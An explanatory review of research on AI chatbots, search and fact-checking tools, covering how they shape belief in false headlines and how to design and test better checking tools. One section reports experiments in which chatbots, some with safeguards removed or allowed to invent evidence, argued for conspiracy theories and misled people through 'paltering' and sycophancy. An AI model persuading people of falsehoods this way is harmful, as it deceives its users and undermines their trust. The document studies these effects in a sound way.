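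The study had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. But rating twice can't explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after another. The chatbot's mistakes were not random, and it may have made them on headlines that were unusual in other ways. Wrong and inconclusive verdicts were also uncommon, so their figures come from far fewer ratings than the others.

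The chatbot's politics had little effect on trust, which moved in the direction of the verdict whether or not people thought the chatbot shared their views. The exception was in the first study, where a correct "true" verdict raised trust less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from the person's politics. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The small effect of politics is more reassuring because many people will choose a tool that suits their politics.

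The evidence on a new story often supports only an inconclusive verdict, so it matters how people respond to one. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, and in the first study it lowered trust in true headlines by about two thirds as much as a verdict of "false" did. But ChatGPT 3.5's uncertainty had raised belief in false headlines. The difference may be due to wording. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that a headline was possible but that it had no information, which sounds mildly encouraging, while the label "Unverifiable" sounds like a warning. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

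He and colleagues suggest that their chatbot helped where ChatGPT 3.5 had not because it could search the web, the headlines were recent, and people could talk to it instead of reading a ready-made answer. A further reason is that all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbot had to cite fact-checkers where it could, so the answer it was looking for nearly always existed already.

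People don't always follow AI advice, however. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, including doctors' diagnoses and two datasets on misinformation (deepfake videos and news headlines). People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. For every 100 cases overall, AI advice corrected about seven mistakes and introduced between two and three new ones.

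The larger problem in those data was under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. The results may differ from those of the chatbot experiments partly because the AI in this analysis gave only a verdict or a probability, while a chatbot gives reasons and sources and can answer objections. Doctors reading scans also have more reason to trust their own judgement than someone reading an unfamiliar headline.

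### When the AI argues for the false claim

A chatbot that finds only misleading pages may end up arguing for a false claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how persuasive such arguments can be, although they told the AI which side to take. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. People who are unsure are a good group to study here because they are the most likely to look something up.

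| Model and instructions | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

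The figures are average changes in belief, in points out of 100. The researchers checked the theories and found about 91% of them false, yet in the first two studies the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Large changes were more common among people who heard the case against a theory, which was usually the correct side. In the first study, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for a theory.

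GPT-5.2 was the exception in the fourth study. It followed the instruction to argue for the theory in only about 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade.

The third study is the most relevant to checking tools because the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. That instruction cut the share of clearly false statements in the case for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and reduced the rise in belief by nearly two thirds. It made no significant difference to the case against them. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

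Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in belief largely to the conversations where GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, but weaker arguments in the other conversations seem to have mattered at least as much. If belief fell by 14.4 points in the 14.8% of conversations where GPT-4o did not argue for the theory and rose by 4.6 points overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. Of the 7.3-point difference between the rises of 11.9 and 4.6 points, about four points come from weaker arguments and about three from GPT-4o not arguing for the theory.

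Even with the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were mostly false, largely by making true statements. It could mention a suspicious fact and leave out the ordinary explanation. The researchers call this use of truthful statements to mislead "paltering". Checking each sentence against its cited page, as researchers did with Google's AI Overviews, would not detect paltering.

A correction reversed the effect in the first study. In a second conversation, people learned that the AI had misled them and why its false statements were wrong. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had read. People who get a wrong answer outside a study rarely receive such a correction.

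People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. In the first two studies, people rated the AI that argued for the theory as giving stronger arguments than the one that argued against it. That pattern reversed when the researchers pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, so the early ratings are not firm evidence that people prefer to be misled.

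*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, posted in August 2026, reports an experiment in which people used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, an electoral system that few of them knew well. The researchers randomly varied whether the information the tool drew on favoured or opposed the system, and whether the tool's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering and agreeable). Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Both had less effect on people who already knew about the system.

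This fits the earlier evidence that much of the persuasion comes from the pages people see, whether they read them directly or through a chatbot's summary. However, an attitude to a voting system is different from belief in a false story, and sycophancy had less effect in the UK trials. In a separate UK trial, the researchers told GPT-4o to be as sycophantic as possible or to argue for a chosen side, but neither instruction produced a clear change in factual beliefs. The estimated difference from an ordinary chatbot was 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12), again too uncertain to show equivalence. The instruction to argue for a side also required accurate information, so it resembled the milder version of the conspiracy experiment.

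The evidence on trust is also mixed. Trust in AI made people easier to persuade in the conspiracy studies. In the voting experiment, it weakened the effect of slanted information, while a general belief that machines are objective strengthened that effect.

### What remains without the AI

People will also have to judge claims without AI to hand. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people from the United States and Britain for four weeks in an online study run from the MIT Media Lab. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether four pairs of headlines and images were real or AI-generated. They then discussed each pair with a chatbot that combined GPT-4o with Google searches, judged the pair again, and then judged new pairs alone.

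The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When people's first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations, far more often than people switched to correct advice in Berger and colleagues' data. But when people judged new pairs alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, nearly all because they increasingly mistook fake pairs for real ones.

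The 21-point gain is probably larger than people would get in practice. The researchers started with 55 pairs and dropped the six that their system misjudged, so the chatbot always argued for the right answer. A system that misjudges 11% of pairs would sometimes persuade people to abandon a correct answer, and the study didn't measure that loss from over-reliance.

The 15.3-point fall is weaker evidence of lost skill than it appears. Participants made those judgements at the end of a session, after discussing four pairs with the chatbot in up to nine exchanges each, so they may have been tired or less careful. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better guide to lasting ability. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the change could be due to chance.

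Rani and colleagues also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, as they acknowledge. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out, and they excluded ten more for failing attention checks. Each remaining person judged only four new pairs alone per session, two of them fake, so a slightly harder set of fakes in the last session could account for some of the fall. The study gives a good reason to look into whether people lose skill, but it can't establish that they do.

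*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a comparison group, which tested a fact-checking system of the same name on 961 Americans. Participants judged whether claims from fact-checking sites were supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. One group received Althea's verdict with its evidence, a second explored the evidence with Althea step by step, a third checked the claim using whatever websites or tools they normally used, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, participants judged claims without Althea.

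| What people did first | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on the same claims, ten days later | Correct on new claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Read Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Checked the claim themselves | 73.2% | Not asked | 77.1% |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal at first, but ten days later people were only 8 to 9 points ahead of the news readers on the claims they had checked with it, about a third of their original lead. Rani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which conversations about conspiracy theories reduced belief for longer. A long conversation about a theory someone already believes may have a more lasting effect than a quick check of an unfamiliar claim.

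On new claims, people who had used Althea did about as well as those who had read the news. They had learned nothing that carried over, but they also showed no sign of losing skill. The margin of error was about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a small loss, though probably not one as large as 15 points. It also involved only one session with the AI, while the MIT study had three.

The people who checked claims themselves did best on new claims, scoring 16 points higher than the news readers. This is weak evidence for ordinary searching, because the researchers recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random alongside the others. Only 46% of the group came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. The lead over the news readers would disappear if the people who dropped out would have got about 48% of the new claims right. Churina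 and colleagues made a worst-case adjustment for the dropouts and still found an advantage over the Althea groups, though a less certain one.

The lead may also reflect habit more than skill. People who had looked claims up in the first session might have done so again in the second, while people who had relied on Althea had just lost their tool. The experiment can't separate habit from skill because the researchers did not record what the people who had looked claims up did in the second session or which pages they read. In everyday life, a habit of looking claims up could help as much as skill at judging them, but only if good pages exist. Professional fact-checkers had already examined nearly all of the claims in the experiment, so a search was likely to find the answer.

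Participants rated the study 4.7 out of 5 overall. The second session for people who had checked claims themselves got 3.5, the lowest rating of any session.

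## Designing AI help for checking claims

In the chatbot experiments, people mostly followed the chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. A checking tool therefore has to reach the right verdict more often, or show its evidence so that people can notice when the verdict is wrong. Its designers can influence both at every step of a check, starting with the query.

### Rewriting the query

Advice to users is unlikely to fix bad queries. Search tips barely changed what people typed, and Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that prompting people to correct for narrow searches did little. Changing the tool worked better, as people revised their beliefs more readily when they used a search engine and a chatbot built to return broader results. Broader results may also expose people to more inaccurate content, and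 Leung, quoted in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, said the team still has to find out when this would happen.

Suppose a reader pastes the 2021 headline about an "engineered famine" into a checking tool. The tool could treat it like this:

1. Split the headline into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Look for wording peculiar to the source by searching for "engineered famine" and for plain "famine" and comparing the sites that come back. A wide gap, like the one that Aslett and colleagues found for this phrase, is a reason to drop it.
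3. Write a neutral query for each claim.
4. Search for the original phrase separately, to see who uses it and whether anyone has rebutted it by name.

| Claim | Neutral query | What a useful page would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread hunger is likely | US food shortage forecast winter 2021 | Forecasts of food supply and prices |
| Lockdowns and vaccine mandates are a cause | effect of vaccine mandates on US food supply | Evidence about farms, transport and food workers |
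| Somebody planned it | evidence US food shortage is deliberate | The accusation itself |

The third query matters most, because good pages about food prices can't settle whether there was a plot. It names the accusation without using a phrase that only believers use. Adding "hoax" or "debunked" would be a mistake, because those words favour rebuttals whether or not the claim is true, so a tool that always added them would make true stories look doubtful. The fourth step also protects true stories, because the words of a true headline should lead to other reports of the same facts.

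Nobody appears to have tested this sequence. It takes at least five searches instead of one, and each extra search adds another chance of retrieving an unreliable page.

Engineers already use language models to rewrite search queries, and *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) compares several methods. One asks a model for extra search terms ten times, wording the request differently each time. Another runs the original query, gives the model the top ten results and has it write five new queries from them. The second method could backfire in a data void. If the top results for "engineered famine" all describe a plot, the new queries will probably use the same vocabulary. For a doubtful claim, it would be safer to have the model write neutral queries before it sees any results.

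Rewording queries can't remove every difference in how much misinformation searches return. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, used the same number of queries for each of three approaches. Queries about alternative medicine returned 1,322 results with possible misinformation, compared with 175 for queries seeking medical information and 74 for queries seeking other patients' stories. Much of that gap probably comes from the subject, since material on alternative cancer treatments is more often wrong however people search for it.

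Checking a story about a foreign event may also require searching in the language of the place where it supposedly happened, since the only debunking may be in that language. A tool could translate the neutral version of the claim for this search, but the search can also return local propaganda, as NewsGuard's test in Mandarin suggests.

### Connecting the tool to finished fact-checks

The most direct way to give a tool better pages is to connect it to a collection of fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tried this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. For each claim, the model had to pick the label PolitiFact had given, out of six ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer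 that it did not have enough information.

The researchers scored the models with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. Each label's F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct with the share of claims deserving the label that received it. A perfect score is 1. A model gets no credit for answering "False" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly false", so a low score exaggerates how badly the model would mislead someone.

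Without any outside information, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored 0.06 higher on average, though one did slightly worse than its standard counterpart. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal, but Google's models did worse with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its answers.

In the curated version, software picked the three, six or nine most similar summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles and gave them to the model. This raised scores by 233% on average. The table shows GPT-4o's results, and its starting score comes from Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

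| What GPT-4o had to work with | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Its training only | 0.27 |
| Web search | About 0.77 |
| Curated summaries | 0.90 |
| Web search and curated summaries | About 0.93 |

The two approximate figures are the starting score plus the published gains. For GPT-4o, web search alone closed about four fifths of the gap between no help and curated summaries, though the paper calls the gains from search moderate. Search often did this by finding the same material as the summaries, since 46% of GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim.

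DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their test can't fully support this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database also held the article about nearly every claim tested, and the software put that article among the top six results 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by finding the right summary and copying its verdict. Repeating the test with the verdicts removed would show how well models reason from the evidence alone.

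The experiment is still strong evidence that a tool should look for an existing fact-check first. It offers little guidance on stories that nobody has checked, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test breaking news. For an unchecked story, the database would still return its six nearest summaries, all about other claims. The tool would need a similarity cut-off, and if no summary met it, the tool would treat the search as having found nothing. Otherwise it will repeat the chatbots' error of answering from a page that is close but wrong.

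The main drawback is limited coverage. PolitiFact's archive averages about four claims a day over 17 years, and most false stories never get a fact-check. Stanford notes that a larger collection would have to cover many subjects, stay up to date and handle conflicting evidence. Users may also object to the choice of sources. The pages OpenAI's search models cited were mostly reliable but leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

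A tool for checking claims has to open the right page as well as find it. According to *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models with search often answer from search snippets without opening the pages, so misleading text in a snippet can end up in the answer. Opening every page is slower and costs more, and some publishers block it.

### Copies, silence and "cannot tell"

The tool then has to work out how many separate accounts appear in the pages it found, since several copies of one story count as a single piece of evidence. Software could compare the pages' wording, quotations, figures and dates, group the copies, and trace each group to its earliest page or to the source it names. This should happen before the language model reads the pages, because models tend to give repeated information extra weight.

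*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes how later writers who reuse published articles can keep a disputed claim in circulation. If they rephrase the articles, as AI makes easy, the copies will share facts but few sentences, and software that only matches text will miss them. Grouping copies together can also make a claim look less well supported than it is, since hundreds of newspapers may print the same careful Associated Press report and count as only one account. The tool should show who the origins are as well as how many there are.

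Sometimes all the pages lead back to one obscure site, and no reliable outlet has covered the story. For the famine headline, an honest answer might read: "Reliable pages discuss food prices, but none of those found examines whether anyone planned a famine. The phrase 'engineered famine' appears on three sites, all carrying the same article." The answer should also give the story's age, since a lack of coverage means little on the first day.

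When an AI tool can't reach a verdict, a summary of what it found and failed to find is more useful than a bare "unverifiable", which can lower trust in true headlines too. The summary at least lets people see why there is no verdict.

Users may still prefer an answer, and chatbots now rarely refuse to give one. The threshold of about 70% accuracy from the experiment by Si and colleagues is a rough guide to when a tool should give a verdict. Below somewhere around that level, a tool would do better to show its evidence without a verdict. Applying this rule requires a good estimate of the tool's accuracy on the claim at hand, which is hardest to get in a data void, where every page may agree.

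### Links and confidence labels

Users see little of this work and judge the answer by what is on the screen. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether raising taxes on the wealthy would increase revenue, and randomly varied what came with the text.

Adding links to an answer raised people's trust in it, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. The text was the same in both cases, so the fake links did not lead anyone to believe a false claim, but they made the answer seem better supported than it was. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so removing them would be a loss. A tool could instead open each page before displaying the link, and drop the link if the page is missing or doesn't contain the statement. This check wouldn't catch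 errors in the page itself.

Li and Aral also coloured passages to show the model's confidence in each one. Trust fell even when the colours marked both high-confidence and low-confidence passages. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has a commercial reason to leave out accurate warnings.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study done partly by Meta staff, found that labels for whole answers had little effect. In the experiment, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with source icons, some marking of high or low confidence, both, or neither.

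People who saw a confidence marking rated correct answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. The marking and the answer's actual correctness therefore had equally small effects on their ratings, so a misleading marking could cancel out the difference people noticed for themselves. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust.

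None of the eight people interviewed could be sure what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, a belief that gives a user no reason to check it.

A claim-checking tool can avoid the problem by reporting details people can verify, such as "two outlets with their own reporters at the scene". The interviewees also wanted source excerpts attached to the statements they support. This would save readers from searching whole articles and would show which statements in AI answers have no support in the cited pages. But an excerpt from a propaganda site would look as convincing as one from a reliable site, so it needs a note about who runs the site.

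### Search results beside the answer

Another option is to put ordinary search results next to the AI's answer. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 560 Americans nine questions with AI answers. Three answers were accurate, three contained a small falsehood and three were wildly wrong. One of the wildly wrong answers was that swallowed gum can wrap around the organs and cause uncontrollable laughter. A comparison group saw only the answers, a second group also saw the top three Google results as fixed images, and a third got a search bar with an editable query already typed in.

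Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less accurate than the comparison group did. Only those who searched for themselves were more confident in their ratings and also rated the accurate answers as more accurate. This differs from the *Nature* result, but the questions came from a well-known set about common misconceptions, so good pages were easy to find. The ready-made query also repeated the question instead of a slanted headline.

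The researchers expected people who run a search themselves to think harder about it. That may be so, but those people could also open pages and scroll past the third result, while the other group had only pictures, so the gain could come from reading more.

In a study of Chinese claims, Guo and colleagues also found that people were right most often when they had both a model's help and the web. People with only the model were right more often than people with only the web. Averaged over four levels of education, adding the web to the model raised accuracy by 1.8 points on claims from before 2023 and by 3.6 points on later ones. The larger gain on later claims is what one would expect if the model's training covered them less well.

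### Checks that people actually use

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, in one case that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. People believed the assistant more when it was more conversational.

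Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to press a button that checked the answer against evidence before they could continue, and a third group could choose whether to press one. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those with the choice did so.

A compulsory check reaches everyone, but people who see one every day may learn to click through it without reading. The people who chose to check may have been more doubtful from the start, which would explain part of their lower trust. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether a check would also help people accept a correct answer. Making a chatbot less chatty has fewer drawbacks, though companies may worry that people will enjoy it less.

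Mike Caulfield, whose advice to ask for a second look at the evidence came up in NPR's test, explains the method in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*. SIFT is his widely taught set of moves for checking information online. The user enters the claim to supply context, skips the first answer, and then asks for the evidence for and against the claim. When Caulfield asked for the evidence on whether a bowling company was bad for leagues, without first entering the post that had raised the question, the answer was closer to advice on whether to go bowling there.

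Caulfield reports over a thousand tests, graded by software he built, in which almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer. He ran them while working with Google on teaching materials for AI Mode. He has not published the data alongside his advice, so the result is promising but hard to assess. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025) describes one example, a doubtful photograph that AI Mode usually identified correctly but sometimes accepted as real. When asked for the evidence on both sides, AI Mode began its answer without a firm conclusion and ended by firmly calling the photo a fake.

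Most users will never learn this trick, so a tool could run the follow-up itself and show only the second answer. That would take longer, and it would not help a reader in a data void. For the famine story, the "for" column would contain the article and its copies, and the "against" column might be empty. Listing points on each side can also make a baseless claim seem like a matter of real debate, as some of Google's summaries about 15-minute cities did.

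### Judging before the AI does

All these designs show people an AI's answer and rely on them to know when to trust it. Berger and colleagues propose a method that doesn't, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the claim without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, breaks the tie.

The outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person only has to work when the first two judgements differ. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

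share of correct answers = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers claims that both people get right, where the AI's judgement can't change the result. The second covers claims that only one of them gets right and the AI also gets right. If people are right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| AI alone | Tree | Claims that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 46% |
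| 77% | 81% | 39% |
| 90% | 87% | 34% |

The tree does better than these people working alone in every row, but an AI that is right more than about 84% of the time does better without them. This weakens the case for a method meant to keep people involved, although there are other reasons to want a person responsible for the decision.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on the ten datasets in which they had found people rejecting correct advice, including one on the political headlines from the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment. On average, the tree was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice. Its lead ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points across the ten datasets, and the least accurate judges gained most. The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

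Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, an independent second person reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time, while people shown that answer as advice adopted it about half as often. The tree did worse than advice when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People shown wrong advice usually kept their own correct answer, but the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time.

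On average, the tree was about 10 points better than advice when the AI was right and 12 points worse when it was wrong, so it beats advice only if the AI is right more than roughly 53% of the time. An AI can easily manage that on a well-covered claim, but perhaps not on a false story published that morning. The tree also needs people who can do the task. In three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, which people spotted barely better than by guessing, advice with explanations beat the tree.

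The researchers simulated the tree by combining judgements that people had already made alone. A second person who knows that a case is disputed might judge it differently. In a real check, the judgements also might not be independent. If both people and the AI search for the same headline and read the same three copied pages, their agreement is almost no extra evidence that they are right. The tool should therefore collect the person's judgement before showing any results, and run its own search with neutral queries.

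The tree suits newsrooms and content moderation teams, where a junior employee could judge every claim and an experienced fact-checker could settle the disagreements. It is less suited to someone checking a story at home, who rarely has a second person to ask.

### Help now and skill later

Judging a claim before using AI also gives people practice. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which students came to rely on AI and learned less, and others in which people benefited from trying a problem themselves before using it. The evidence that AI reduces people's skill at checking claims is still weak, but the Althea experiment found no gain in skill either.

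In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield argues that a tool can both help people now and teach them. In one of his classes, students look at a study that supposedly shows chocolate improves memory. They first follow the links to the original paper, whose highlights mention flavanols, a group of plant compounds, but not chocolate. Then they ask the AI for a table that matches each piece of evidence with a rebuttal and rates its strength, and they argue about it in pairs. Caulfield argues that beginners can't come up with the rival explanations themselves but can investigate them once they have a list. He describes enthusiastic workshops but reports no measurement of what students could do afterwards without the AI.

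Whether a tool should show evidence before a verdict depends on who is asking. A pupil has time to look at the evidence first, while a parent who has heard that the local water is poisoned needs an answer quickly. A tool could ask everyone for a guess first and let people turn this step off. But people tend to stick to their first answer, and someone whose wrong guess conflicts with the tool's answer may keep that guess if no one else can settle the disagreement. This design could therefore teach people more while correcting fewer of their mistakes.

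## Testing whether a checking tool improves belief

No experiment has yet compared ordinary search, an AI summary, a web-searching chatbot and no help at all on the same fresh claims, so we don't know whether AI tools reproduce the search effect or correct it. Settling the question would take a trial with roughly 120 false claims and 5,000 people, which is far more claims than earlier studies used but not many more people.

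### Choosing the claims

Researchers should choose claims by a fixed rule, because those who look for fakes will tend to find the ones that look fake. Aslett and colleagues used such a rule, taking each day's most popular articles from set groups of sites. Elsweiler and colleagues looked for new articles that they believed were fake, with help from GPT-4, and then asked fact-checkers to confirm. They suspect that this explains why their participants did slightly better than those in study 5.

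Testing many claims matters as much as having a rule for choosing them. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) point out that an experiment's result may depend on the topic the researchers happened to choose, and they recommend sampling many topics. A trial that uses only two or three false stories mostly shows how the tool affects belief in those stories.

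The sample should include old and new claims, true and false ones, claims from mainstream and low-quality outlets, and claims with and without reliable coverage. Some combinations will be nearly empty, because popular false articles rarely come from mainstream outlets. But the sample must include true articles from low-quality sites. If every true claim came from a famous newspaper and every false one from an unknown site, a tool could score well just by favoring famous outlets.

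To get old claims, the team can run the same selection rule six months before the trial and save the claims it picks. Every claim taken from a fact-checking site would already have a good page about it, so the team should avoid that source even though it would be easier. To measure coverage, two researchers can search for each claim in neutral words on the day people judge it and record whether any reliable page addresses the claim itself. They should do this before seeing any results, so that nobody can use a lack of coverage to explain away a bad outcome.

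At least five professional fact-checkers should label each article before any participant sees it. They should not use the tools being tested, because their labels might then repeat a chatbot's mistakes. Fact-checkers often disagreed in the *Nature* experiments, so the team should report disputed articles, those whose label would change if one fact-checker switched, separately. Dropping them would hide the cases where searching seems to do most harm. Articles that the panel can't classify as true or false have no right answer and should not count towards discernment.

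Studies 1 and 5 of the *Nature* paper collected five articles a day for 22 days and found 30 false ones. At that rate, collecting 60 fresh false claims would take about 44 days, and collecting 60 old ones would take another 44 days earlier in the year. The panel would rate about 440 articles in total. Five ratings per article, at the $10 per rating that Aslett and colleagues paid, would cost about $22,000.

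### Five groups

| Group | What people can use | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The article alone | Shows what people believe without checking |
| Ordinary search | A search engine with AI summaries hidden | Shows whether searching still raises belief in false claims |
| AI summary | The same engine with summaries showing | Shows what the summary changes |
| Chatbot | A web-searching chatbot | Shows whether a single written answer does better than links |
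| Redesigned tool | A chatbot that searches in neutral words, groups copied pages and reports missing coverage | Shows whether the new design improves on the ordinary chatbot |

The test needs an ordinary search group because the *Nature* experiments ended in 2021, and searching may no longer raise belief in false claims. If it doesn't, a chatbot that leaves belief unchanged is no improvement on search. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now have AI features, so people in the search group will also see AI output unless researchers block it. A browser extension can hide AI summaries, as Agarwal and Sen's did.

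The team should recruit all five groups at the same time and assign people at random. Churina and colleagues later added their group of people who checked claims themselves, so that group's good results are hard to interpret. Everyone should also install the same browser extension before being assigned. The two groups in study 5 had different plug-ins, and far more of the search group dropped out. If people who dislike the extension leave before assignment, their leaving can't unbalance the groups.

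Elsweiler and colleagues avoided plug-ins by showing the article and a search tool side by side on one page that recorded queries, clicks and times. This setup is easier for participants, but it tests a custom-built tool instead of the products people use at home.

Each person should judge a claim once, after using whatever tools their group may use. Having people judge it both before and after using them would require fewer participants, but rereading the claim and wanting to be consistent could both affect the second answer.

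### What to measure

Participants should judge each claim on the two scales that all the *Nature* experiments used. The main results are the share of false claims rated true, the share of true claims rated true, and discernment. The team should report all three, because a tool that makes people doubt everything will lower belief in false claims but do harm by lowering belief in true ones too.

Some studies measure discernment differently, by averaging each person's accuracy over all the claims they saw. With five false claims and one true one, somebody who calls everything false would score five out of six. Subtracting the share of false claims believed from the share of true claims believed avoids this problem.

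Researchers should also ask participants how confident they are, and report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, found that chatbot users in India became less confident than the comparison group. They suggest that these users had become suitably cautious. They may be right, but an average over all answers can't distinguish doubt about wrong answers from doubt about right ones.

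Their experiment also shows how hard it is to measure lasting effects. They showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. One group then got no correction, while the others got links, a written explanation or a chatbot that questioned them step by step. The chatbot immediately improved accuracy by 0.097 standard deviations. A week later, without help, no group kept an advantage. The chatbot group had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the comparison group (p = 0.09).

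Jaidka and colleagues lean towards treating this decline as real, and note that their test had only 49% power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists). But they calculated power from the effect they observed, which only restates the p-value. A result at exactly p = 0.05 always has about 50% power when calculated this way. A calculation made beforehand would have been more useful. Detecting a gap of 0.097 standard deviations takes about 1,670 people per group, but they had about 535 at the follow-up.

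In the American sample, people who had received any of the three corrections did better than the comparison group when they saw the same claim again a week later, but not when they saw new claims. The researchers attribute this to repetition, but the comparison group had also seen the repeated claims before, so a simpler explanation is that people remembered the corrections.

The follow-up should therefore use only new claims, about three weeks later, with the same test for every group. The test should come at the start of the session, because Rani and colleagues tested people alone after several long conversations, when participants may have been tired. Perhaps three in ten people will not return, so the smallest effect the follow-up can detect will be larger than in the first session.

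### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose 30% of people believe a false claim without help and 36% believe it after searching. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial needs this many judgements of false claims in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 960

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but two judgements by the same person are somewhat alike, since some people believe nearly everything. This correlation multiplies the number of judgements needed by the design effect, which is 1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ, where *k* is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by one person. If each person judges two false claims and ρ is 0.1 (an invented figure), the design effect is 1.1 and the trial needs 1,056 judgements, or 528 people, per group.

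Searching may raise belief in one false story by 20 points and lower belief in another by 5, depending on what the search returns. A study in which thousands of people judged only those two stories would measure the effect on them very precisely but provide little evidence about other stories.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, for experiments in which different groups of people judge the same items. For this trial it simplifies to:

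standard error² = 0.44 × *D* ÷ *N* + *s*² ÷ *c*

*N* is the number of judgements of false claims per group, *D* is the design effect for people (1.1), *c* is the number of false claims, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true search effect across claims. The 0.44 is the sum of the two products in the first formula. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first term, while adding claims shrinks the second.

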